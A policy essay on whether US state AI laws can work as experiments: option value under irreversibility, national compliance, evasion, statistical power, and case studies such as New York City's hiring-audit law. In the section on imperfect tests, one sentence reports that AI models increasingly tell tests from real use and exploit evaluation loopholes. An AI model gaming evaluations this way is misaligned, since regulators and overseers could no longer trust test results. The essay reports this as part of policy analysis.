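Time runs in one direction, so in a trivial sense nobody can undo any loss, as Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes. He suggests that the word might refer either to lost flexibility or to the loss of something distinctive that nothing can replace. For state trials it helps to separate three cases:

- **Final for one person.** A patient dies after an insurer's software wrongly refuses her treatment. Repealing the rule that allowed this does nothing for her, but it protects the next patient.
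- **Still spreading.** The harm continues after the state has removed its cause, as with released weights or resistant bacteria.
- **No chance to correct course.** The harm destroys people's ability to respond, as it would if they could no longer shut down an AI system that was acting against them.

A state can learn by trial and error even when some losses are final for the people who suffer them. Doctors have long used the results of drug trials in which patients died to treat other patients better. A state needs only to notice the deaths that occur under a rule, work out what caused them and change the rule.

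If a harm keeps spreading, the state can still learn the same lesson, but too late to prevent that harm. If people can no longer correct course, there may be nobody left to use the lesson. In both cases, the trial causes the outcome it was meant to help people avoid.

Releasing a weak model may still show how quickly people remove its safeguards, which is useful to know before anyone releases a strong one. But this helps only to the extent that the strong model resembles the weak one, and the earlier release won't reveal a capability that first appears in the strong model.

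States can still learn from experiments that cause deaths or other irreversible losses, but those losses limit which experiments are ethical. A doctor who wants to test a risky drug needs the patient's consent, real doubt about which treatment is better, and a plan for stopping early if one group does much worse. A legislature can't get every resident's consent, and a legislative vote is a poor substitute. At a minimum, the legislature should not choose a rule it believes is worse for residents just to see what happens. It should first learn what it can from old claims files and laboratory tests, and decide in advance which results would make it stop. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the issue, because if insurers already use the software, patients already face the risk, probably with nobody recording the results.

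### What it is worth to wait

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle under which people give something up to keep things as they are while they gather information. Two papers from 1974 show how to work out when the sacrifice is worthwhile.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a highway around Paris that would have cut through public forests. If the planners spared the forests, they could still build the road later, but they could not restore the forests after building it. Sparing the forests therefore had option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, reached a similar result for projects with uncertain environmental costs. Economists call this kind of option value "quasi-option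 value" to distinguish it from related ideas.

Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a new AI product. The product yields 10 in each of two periods, with a 10 percent chance of proving harmful after the first. If it does, the second period brings a loss, *L*, instead of the 10. The government could also hold the product back for one period, find out whether it is harmful, and then allow it only if it is safe. The two choices are worth:

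- Allow now: 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × *L*) = 19 − 0.1*L*
- Wait and learn: 0 + (0.9 × 10) = 9

| Loss if the product is harmful | Value of allowing it now | Value of waiting to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20, because the government can stop the harm | 17 | 9 |
| 150, permanent | 4 | 9 |
| 200, permanent | −1 | 9 |

The losses of 20 and 200 could come from the same harm. If it causes a loss of 20 each period, the total is 20 if the government can stop it after one period and 200 if it runs for ten.

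With a stoppable loss of 20, waiting is worth 8 less than allowing the product now. With a permanent loss of 200, allowing it now is worse than never allowing it, even if waiting would teach us nothing. The middle row shows what the 1974 papers added. An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare allowing the product now, which is worth 4, only with never allowing it, and would recommend approval. But waiting is worth 9. The same error would occur for any permanent loss between 100 and 190. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

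Allowing a product now can be better than waiting even when the possible loss is permanent. If the permanent loss were 80, allowing the product now would be worth 11, and waiting would still be worth 9. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the 1974 paper making the same point, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but they may still exceed the costs. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) found that irreversibility favors caution in more situations than economists had recognized, with an exception when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

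### Learning while waiting

Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning during a delay from the value of merely being able to act later. In the example with a permanent loss of 200, the entire value of waiting, 9, comes from learning. Without new information, the government would face another bad bet a period later, turn it down, and end up with 0.

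Waiting for test results is much less valuable when the tests are imperfect. If a test catches 80 percent of harmful products, the value of waiting falls from 9 to 5. If it catches half, the value falls to zero. A product that passes still has about a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 200, so the government should refuse it anyway. This matters for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

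Some information also comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, which a company may have to drill to find. This strengthens the case for drilling a few exploratory wells. They thought environmental damage was usually different, since researchers could study a forest without cutting it down. Both situations occur with AI. Researchers can test a model for dangerous misuse before its release, including by retraining it to do harm, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists as a priority. But they would struggle to learn in a laboratory how years of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely teenagers.

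When only use will reveal the harm, a trial in one state can serve as the exploratory well. Suppose a state with 2 percent of the country's people allows the product, and the others wait to see what happens. If the harm would be permanent but stays in that state, the trial is worth the following to the country as a whole:

0.2 + 9 − (0.1 × 4) = 8.8

The 0.2 is the state's benefit in the first period, the 9 is the expected benefit to the whole country in the second, and the 4 is 2 percent of 200. The trial is worth almost as much as a perfect test. If the harm escapes and affects everyone, the country risks the full 200:

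0.2 + 9 − (0.1 × 200) = −10.8

This is worse than allowing the product everywhere, which is worth −1, because the whole country bears the full risk but gets only a fiftieth of the first period's benefit. A small trial is safer than a large one only if the harm is contained.

Even the good version encourages free-riding, because the state that runs the trial expects to lose 0.02 while the other states gain a total of 8.82. If the trial could cause deaths, compensating that state would not remove the ethical objection.

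### The cost of delay

In the example, waiting gives up the 10 that the product would have yielded in the first period. For a tool that helps doctors find tumors, waiting could also mean lost lives. Delay can also close off a choice. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a forum essay on this kind of reasoning, suggests asking how much of the same benefit people could still get by acting later, and warns that the chance to act may be gone by then.

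Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter discusses climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but warming continues while governments decide. Legislators face the same difficulty with AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Sanders also worries that proof may arrive too late for regulation to limit the damage.

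Option value does not consistently argue for or against regulation, because which choice is easier to reverse depends on the product's situation. If a developer has not yet released a model's weights, holding them back keeps more choices open, since they can be published later. If a product is already in wide use and the harm is growing, a law that the legislature can repeal may be easier to undo than another two years of inaction.

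### Combining the two tests

Each risk should be judged separately on containment and reversibility, because a contained harm may be permanent and a national one may be easy to stop. If the harm is contained and reversible, a state can try a rule and repeal it if it fails, and only that state bears the consequences. If the harm is contained but irreversible, other states can still learn from the trial, but the ethical limit applies to the state that runs it. If the harm crosses borders but can be stopped, a trial is tolerable as long as neighboring states can object or get compensation. If the harm crosses borders and can't be stopped, a trial in one state puts people in every state at risk.

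| | People can repair the harm or stop it from growing | The harm is permanent or keeps spreading |
|---|---|---|
| **Most of the harm stays in the state** | | |
| **Much of the harm falls outside the state** | | |

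## Whether a state law leaves a comparison that can be measured

Suppose Iowa restricts insurers' software, and wrongful denials of care fall by a fifth the next year. The rule may have caused the drop, but insurers might also have bought better software that year, or doctors might have learned to write requests that the software accepts. To measure the rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened in Iowa without it. They usually do this with a comparison group of similar people or states that the law doesn't cover. If wrongful denials also fell by a fifth in Nebraska, which had no such rule, Iowa's rule probably did little.

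Comparing Iowa with Nebraska works only if Iowa's law changes what insurers do in Iowa but not in Nebraska. If insurers follow the rule in both states, both improve. If they find a way around it in Iowa, neither state changes. Either way, the two states look alike afterwards, and a legislator in a third state can't tell from the numbers whether the rule worked in both states or in neither.

### When a company follows one state's rule everywhere

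National compliance means that a firm chooses to follow one state's rule everywhere instead of only in that state. That choice depends mostly on what it costs to treat one state differently.

Suppose it costs a firm $10 million a year to follow a rule for all its American customers, and the cost is proportional to the number of customers. The state that passed the rule is California, with 12 percent of the market. The firm has three options:

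- Comply everywhere, for $10 million.
- Comply only in that state, for $1.2 million plus *F*, the extra cost of building and running a separate version.
- Leave the state and give up the profit it makes there.

Complying everywhere is cheaper than making a separate version when 10 < 1.2 + *F*, which means *F* is more than $8.8 million. More generally, the firm complies everywhere when *F* exceeds (1 − *s*) × *C*, where *s* is the state's share of the market and *C* is the cost of national compliance, unless leaving is cheaper still.

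To add the third option, suppose the product earns $200 million a year, spread evenly over the population. All figures below are in millions of dollars.

| State and cost of a separate version (*F*) | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Leave the state | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, *F* = 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 24 | Builds a separate version |
| California, *F* = 9 | 10 | 10.2 | 24 | Complies everywhere |
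| Wyoming, *F* = 0.1 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.4 | Builds a separate version |
| Wyoming, *F* = 5 | 10 | 5.02 | 0.4 | Leaves |

Researchers get a clean test of the rule only if the firm makes a separate version for the state. If the firm complies everywhere, there is no untreated group. If it leaves the state, researchers can still compare states, but they will be measuring the effect of losing the product rather than the effect of the rule. Firms are more likely to change the product everywhere when a large state passes the rule, and more likely to withdraw it when a small state does.

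The comparison can also disappear as a law spreads. If *F* is $5 million and one separate version serves every state with the rule, the firm keeps two versions until those states make up half the market. After that, it is cheaper to comply everywhere, so the remaining states get the compliant version without passing the law and no longer work as a comparison group.

The assumption that costs rise with the number of customers makes state experiments look more workable than they are. If a rule requires a $10 million safety test of a model, the test costs the same whether the model is offered only in California or across the whole country. The firm saves nothing by limiting compliance to one state, so it will comply everywhere even if *F* is small.

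### Which duties a firm can confine to one state

Duties tied to a place are the easiest to confine. New York City's hiring law requires employers to notify applicants about automated screening. An employer knows where each job is, so it can comply by using a different form letter only for people applying for jobs in the city.

Online services can estimate a user's location from their internet address and switch features on or off by state. A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026 bans AI tools that "nudify" photographs of people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The developer xAI said it had disabled the capability in its chatbot Grok for users in Minnesota. It also reported blocking or filtering over 10 percent more image-editing requests from the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. This is close to an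 ideal comparison for researchers, because the same product works differently in Minnesota than in other states. But the law had been in effect for only two months when a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it on October 2, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported, so there is little data to compare.

The effects of an audit requirement are harder to confine to one state than those of a notice requirement. If a vendor audits its hiring software because Colorado requires it and finds a bias against older applicants, it will probably fix the software for every customer. Applicants in other states would then benefit too, making it harder to measure the law's effect by comparing Colorado with those states.

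Rules on how a developer trains a model are the hardest to test by comparing states. Training a leading model takes months and produces one set of weights, which the developer then uses everywhere. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that labs cannot train a model to fit the policies of one state or even a handful of states. A developer can still add filters for one state after training, so rules on what a chatbot may write are easier to confine to one state than rules on training.

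A developer that publishes its weights can't confine anything to one state. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) add in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that mandatory disclosures are hard to divide by state. A company that published its safety procedures for only one state would probably violate the statute, because its procedures are the same everywhere.

The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* takes the opposite view. It describes AI companies as already customizing their products for different jurisdictions, with tools such as geolocation and features they can switch off. That is right for anything a company delivers from its own servers, as Grok in Minnesota shows, but it doesn't address Frazier's point about training. The two sides mostly describe different duties, and a single state statute can contain both.

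### One state legislating for the country

Critics of state AI laws often start from the concern that companies will follow a large state's rules nationwide. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that the ideal of states as laboratories "does not work when just one or two large states" effectively impose their standard on everyone. Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants Congress to preempt state rules on the most capable models and on bias audits, but let states keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection.

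In a 1997 article on internet regulation, the legal scholar Dan Burk noticed that a strict state rule can keep other states from trying looser ones, while a loose rule doesn't keep them from trying stricter ones. If online services all follow the strictest state's rule nationwide, the country never finds out whether a looser rule would have worked as well.

Frazier objects more to people living under rules they had no vote on than to the lost comparison. He quotes the sponsor of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, who said it would "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe." Frazier reads this as an admission that the sponsor meant to regulate beyond New York.

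Perault and Ramaswamy make a similar argument, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies and so would benefit from lighter rules. They say small developers suffer most because such companies can't easily keep their products out of a state or pass the costs on to customers. A developer in Washington State that does no business in New York could still be liable there if someone else deployed its model in New York.

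A company that treats Texans like Californians removes the comparison between the two states, whether it chose to or was forced to. No California official makes it comply in Texas, so its compliance there could be called voluntary. That is accurate for a firm that could run a separate version for less than the cost of national compliance, or could leave California without much loss. It is not accurate for a developer of open weights, which can't keep its model out of California even if it wants to.

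Another reply is that states have vetoes and voters, which stop many of the laws that critics fear. Newsom's 2024 veto is one example, and Thierer's own testimony includes others. Colorado's legislature delayed its AI law, and its governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to preempt it. The Democratic governors of Connecticut and New York also voiced doubts about a patchwork of state rules. These checks protect outsiders when their interests match those of voters or companies inside the state. An AI developer in San Francisco can lobby the California legislature and threaten to move, but a Texan who preferred the product as it was before a California law changed it can't do much about that law.

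In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, defends the patchwork as a way to discover what works, because "parallel beats serial." He also thinks the cost of complying with rules on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is "a rounding error" for the few large firms those rules cover.

He may be right about the cost, but a low cost undermines his argument about parallel trials. In the model above, the less national compliance costs, the more likely a firm is to comply everywhere instead of making a separate version. If compliance costs $1 million instead of $10 million, the firm complies everywhere once *F* exceeds $0.88 million. If five states pass cheap rules, firms may then follow all five in all fifty states at once. The rules might make people safer, but nobody could tell which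 one was responsible.

### What the Constitution allows

Opponents of these laws also go to court. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for an industry group, explains that courts have long interpreted Congress's power over interstate commerce as placing an implied limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause.

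The clearest violation is a law that favors a state's own businesses over outsiders. Few AI laws openly do this. Most of the argument is about laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike but impose costs in other states. Courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970) to these laws, and strike one down if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Some courts also strike down laws that control transactions wholly outside the state. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected a Minnesota drug-price law because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states if the drug eventually reached a Minnesotan.

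The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law. *Supreme Court Upholds California Animal Welfare Law* (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2023) describes how the Court rejected the claim that California was unlawfully regulating the industry outside its borders. The Court pointed out that producers could convert all their farms, convert some and keep that pork separate, or stop selling in California. These are the same three options as in the model of the firm.

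The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Three doubted that judges should ever weigh out-of-state costs against in-state benefits, since the two have no common scale. Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) notes that a majority still kept the test. Four dissenters took the burden on out-of-state producers more seriously, citing an estimated 9.2 percent rise in production costs and effects on farmers who might never sell in California.

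For online services, much depends on whether a company can tell where its users are. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on online adult material because publishers had no practical way to separate New Yorkers from everyone else. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that *Ross* supports judging the validity of such laws partly by whether geolocation is feasible. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law and acknowledged how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a free speech case, though, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

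AI cases in 2026 raised these questions without giving a clear answer:

- **Colorado.** In April, xAI challenged the state's AI law, arguing among other things that it regulates how developers build AI outside Colorado (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*). The Justice Department joined the suit but concentrated on equal protection. A judge then suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, as NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) reported. That order left the commerce question open.
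- **Minnesota.** xAI's case against the nudification law rests on the First Amendment and not on the Commerce Clause, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

In July, a judge let the trade group NetChoice add a Commerce Clause claim to its case against Maryland's children's privacy code, which is not an AI law. He did not decide whether the claim was correct, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026). Even the California pork law is back in court. Feed Strategy reports that a judge has let the meat processor Triumph pursue a claim that the law's structure discriminates against out-of-state companies, supported by more specific facts than the producers offered in *Ross*.

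If a firm can build a separate version for one state, the legal challenge to that state's law is weaker and a comparison with other states remains possible. But a law can survive in court and still fail as an experiment. *Ross* allows producers to convert every farm in the country to meet California's standard, and if they all did, there would be no other pork to compare.

### When users and firms get around the law

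State age checks for pornography sites are an example of escape. Louisiana's law, which took effect in January 2023, requires sites with a substantial share of adult content to verify that visitors are adults. Twenty-five states had active laws like it by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google searches to see how people responded to state age-verification laws. Pornhub, one of the two largest pornography sites, checked ages in Louisiana and withdrew from all but one of the states that later passed such laws. XVideos, the other, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws, and states would have struggled to collect fines from it.

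The researchers compared each state's searches with an estimate of what they would have been without the law. The basic method, synthetic control, blends data from several states without such a law to match the state's searches before its law began. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. To cover many states whose laws began on different dates, they used a variant that estimates common trends from the states without laws. They registered their hypotheses in advance but had already analyzed Louisiana, so only the other states tested the hypotheses on new results. They then repeated the analysis with different reasonable choices, producing 3,200 estimates, and the pattern held.

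| Search term | Change over three months, compared with the estimate for no law |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, which complied or withdrew | −51% |
| XVideos, which did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPN, a tool that can hide a user's location | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

Texas offers a check because a court delayed its law for a few months. Searches for Pornhub dropped only after the law took effect and the site left.

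This is encouraging for measurement because the sites treated states differently, which left a comparison group, and the researchers needed only three months of data after each law began. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), recommends the method for evaluating other laws that start at different times in different states.

Legislators wanted to keep children away from pornography, but the authors measured Google searches, and Google's data doesn't include age. It also scales each search term to its own busiest week, so the figures can't show whether XVideos gained as many visitors as Pornhub lost. The authors think total consumption probably fell, but the rise in searches for "porn" gives some reason for doubt. VPNs are another problem, because someone in Utah who uses one to appear to be in Colorado may be counted in a comparison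 state's data instead of Utah's.

In most of these states, the 51 percent drop also reflects a site blocking visitors rather than checking their ages. *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025), a think tank paper that also uses search data, notes that many adult sites blocked whole states instead of building a verification system. For Pornhub, even Texas, with about 9 percent of the US population, wasn't worth the cost of compliance.

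People can evade AI laws in similar ways. A teenager whose state restricts companion chatbots can use a VPN, switch to a foreign service or run an open model at home. The more people do this, the smaller the law's measured effect will be. That would be the law's real effect in practice, since legislators can't prevent all evasion, but it would not show that the protections fail for the people who get them.

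### How many incidents it takes

Even with a clean comparison, a state may have too few incidents to show whether a law worked. Suppose two states of equal size each expect 20 incidents a year of some AI harm, and a law in one of them halves the number. After a year the expected counts are 20 and 10. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is the square root of the two counts added together:

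10 ÷ √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.8 standard errors

Researchers usually want a gap of about 2 standard errors before they rule out chance. After two years the expected incident counts are 40 and 20, so the expected gap is 20 ÷ √60, or about 2.6 standard errors. Even then, chance would push the result below 2 more than a quarter of the time, so a law that prevents half of all incidents could easily look ineffective.

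Having more untreated states helps a great deal, as long as they are alike apart from chance:

| Effect of the law | States compared with the one that passed it | Expected gap after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves incidents | 1 | 1.8 standard errors | 2.6 |
| Halves incidents | 20 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Cuts incidents by a fifth | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Cuts incidents by a fifth | 20 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

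With one comparison state, a one-fifth reduction would take nine years to reach 2 standard errors. If even some firms choose to comply nationwide, the gap between the states shrinks and the reduction becomes harder to detect.

AI incidents may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If one faulty update causes all 20 incidents in a year, they are closer to one observation than to 20.

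A few years without a rare disaster reveal little about whether a law prevents it. If a state expects a disaster once in 50 years, the chance of five years without one is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, even with no law. If a legislator thinks it equally likely that her law removes the risk completely and that it does nothing, five years without a disaster should raise her estimate that it works from 50 percent to only about 52.5 percent. It would take roughly 150 years without a disaster before that record would be surprising in the absence of the law. A state that wants to learn about such risks has to measure something more frequent, such as near misses or failed safety tests, and hope that it rises and falls with the risk of disaster.

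### Changing models, missing reports and bundled rules

Collecting data for longer is the standard remedy for small numbers, but developers replace AI models quickly. If every state gets the new model on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but a four-year average covers several different products and may not apply to the one that other legislatures now have to regulate. Statutes also become outdated. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that legislators had to amend New York's safety bill within months of its introduction to cover distillation, a way of building one model from another's outputs.

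The number of recorded incidents depends on who reports them. A law might cut the true number of incidents from 20 to 10 but also require companies to report them, raising the share recorded from 40 to 80 percent. The state would then record 8 incidents, the same as a neighbor without the law that had 20 incidents and recorded 40 percent of them. The law would appear to have had no effect, even though it halved the number of incidents. If it had only improved reporting, the state would record 16 incidents, and the law would appear to have doubled the harm. Counting incidents the same way in both states, starting before the law takes effect, solves this problem and is one of the evaluation designs that legislators can build into a statute.

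Many AI laws also bundle several duties. If complaints fall after a state requires audits, notices and a right to appeal, another state can copy the whole package but can't tell which part to keep. It may pay for an expensive audit when a one-page notice caused the entire drop. Comparing several states could help separate the effects if their laws combine the duties differently, but probably not if they all copy the same bill.

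### What breach notification laws show

Researchers have measured the effects of one kind of state technology law under fairly difficult conditions. In the 2000s, states began requiring companies to tell customers when their personal data was lost or stolen. The theory was that customers would protect themselves and companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti tested this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), using identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet have one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of known identity thefts,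 so the reduction came to roughly 2 percent of the total.

An effect that small would be undetectable in most AI data. In the two-state example, each state would need about 2,100 incidents before the expected gap from a 6.1 percent reduction reached 2 standard errors, which would take about a century at 20 incidents a year. Identity theft was common enough for the effect to be estimated, and a federal agency collected reports from every state. Those reports were still imperfect, since a letter about stolen data might prompt someone to report a theft she would otherwise have ignored, making the laws look less effective than they were.

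The same team had reached a different result three years earlier. HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not So Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) summarized their workshop paper, which found "no statistically significant effect" even after allowing for income, urbanization, the strictness of each law and interstate commerce. That result meant only that any effect was too small for the analysis to detect, but a legislator who had read only the workshop paper might well have concluded that the laws didn't work.

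Breach laws also differ from one another. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research by Kesari, who sorted the laws by whom companies must notify, who can sue, and how likely harm must be before the duty to notify applies. He used synthetic controls to investigate which kinds work, which a single average for all breach laws can't show.

California's breach law, the first, took effect in 2003, and the favorable estimate came eight years later. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws are effective "far from settled" and notes that every state had one by about 2022. No state without a breach law is left to serve as a comparison.

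## Hiring, insurance, health care and driverless cars

Many AI systems affect people in one place, as when an employer turns down a job applicant, an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's scan, or a driverless car hits someone. States have long regulated all three activities and already have agencies to supervise them, so if state experiments work anywhere in AI, they should work here. These cases mostly do well on the first three tests. Results on the fourth are mixed, mainly because nobody collects the right records.

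| Case | Harm contained | Harm reversible | Law's effect contained | Effect measurable in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Mostly | Partly: an employer can drop a biased tool, but the applicant has lost the job | Notices yes, audits less so | No |
| California's rule on insurance denials | Yes | Mostly, by paying late | Yes | Yes, if outside doctors review a sample of files |
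| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Yes | Not always | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Driverless car permits | Yes | Not for people who die, but the state can stop the cars | Usually, though not in November 2026 | Yes for crashes, much less so for the rules themselves |
| A state agency's own software | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the agency checks |

### Hiring software in New York City

The best-known trial of an AI hiring rule took place in a city, but the tests apply to a city just as they do to a state. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions, and it took effect in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for employers that use such software:

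- Hire an independent auditor to check the tool for bias every year.
- Post a summary of the latest audit on a public website.
- Tell candidates in the city that the tool will assess them.

For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but does not set a minimum. The hope was that applicants would avoid employers with low ratios, and that employers would buy fairer software to avoid losing applicants.

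The harm is fairly local. The law covers jobs based in the city, plus remote jobs that report to an office there. A biased tool can do lasting damage to someone who needed the job, but the employer can stop using the tool the same day. Employers across the Hudson River in New Jersey were a natural comparison group, because they hire some of the same workers and don't have to follow the city's law.

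For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5 percent) and 13 notices (3 percent). The students could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that gives the score a weight of 45 percent and an interview 55 percent can conclude that the law doesn't apply, while a competitor that reverses the weights has to publish an audit of the same software.

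An employer with no posted audit might also have no such tool, not know about the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have run an audit and kept the result private. The researchers called this "null compliance." They could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had the same difficulty. It relied on complaints, and an applicant who doesn't know software rejected her has no reason to complain. New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective." The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA. His office said the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their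 use of AI or post audits (summary reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

This supports the argument by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that state and local governments often lack the technical staff to enforce their AI rules. The department has since committed to more proactive enforcement, and DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 that their risk had increased. More enforcement should raise the number of posted audits, but that increase wouldn't show whether employers discriminate less.

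The posted audits can't show this because employers have some choice about what the public sees. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with bad ratios did not post their audits. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, 60 have ratios above 0.8, and only those 60 publish. The next year, ten of the 60 switch to software with ratios below 0.8 and stop publishing. The public now sees 50 audits, all with ratios above 0.8, although discrimination has become more common.

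Employers have a financial reason not to post their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 for a full year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a posted audit with a low ratio could help someone bring one.

Even complete posting would not have shown whom employers finally hired, because an impact ratio describes only a tool's selections. The law did not require employers to report hires by group, before and after it took effect, for jobs inside and outside the city, nor did it create a central register of audits. *Null Compliance* concluded that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing employment discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. The rule's local reach limited the damage it could do if it failed, but nobody recorded the outcomes needed to tell whether it worked.

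The city's experience offers lessons on writing a disclosure law. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Another legislature could set a clearer definition and require employers to file audits in one place, but it still wouldn't know whether bias audits reduce bias.

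### Insurance denials

Health insurance is more likely to allow a clean trial, because states license insurers and can demand their files. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, insurers may use software to sort requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The patients are in California, and insurers can correct most mistakes by paying late. The law's effect is also easy to confine to the state, because an insurer can send Californian cases to a doctor without changing its process in Arizona.

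Federal law generally stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover most workers who get insurance through a job. This weakens the protection but could let researchers compare Californians in plans the state law covers with those in plans it doesn't. The comparison would fail if insurers that administer both kinds of plan changed their procedures for both.

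Insurers deny care often enough to provide plenty of data, but it is harder to tell which denials were wrong. A lower denial rate might mean fewer mistakes or just more approvals of unnecessary treatment. California has some evidence because patients there can ask for an independent medical review, in which outside doctors decide whether the plan should have paid, and the state publishes the decisions. But most patients never ask for one, and the law could change which patients do. If the law mainly removed obvious mistakes, and patients are most likely to challenge those, the reviews would make it look more effective than it was.

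A state could avoid this problem by having outside doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals. Suppose 20 percent of refusals in Iowa are wrong before a new rule and 16 percent after it. With 1,000 files from each year, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. To compare Iowa's change with Nebraska's, where the share stays at 20 percent, the doctors would need about 2,000 files from each state in each year for similar precision. At half an hour per file, reviewing all 8,000 would take 4,000 hours, about a year's work for two doctors.

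The review is cheap compared with what insurers spend on claims, and a state may not need a new statute to require it. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, finances about a fifth of national health spending, according to Sanders. States administer the program and could write the review into their contracts with the insurers that run Medicaid plans.

The review might find that the rule had no effect because doctors signed off on each of the software's recommendations after a few seconds, without changing any decisions. Other states would want to know that before copying the rule.

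### A ban on AI therapy

Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025, when it banned AI systems from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes.

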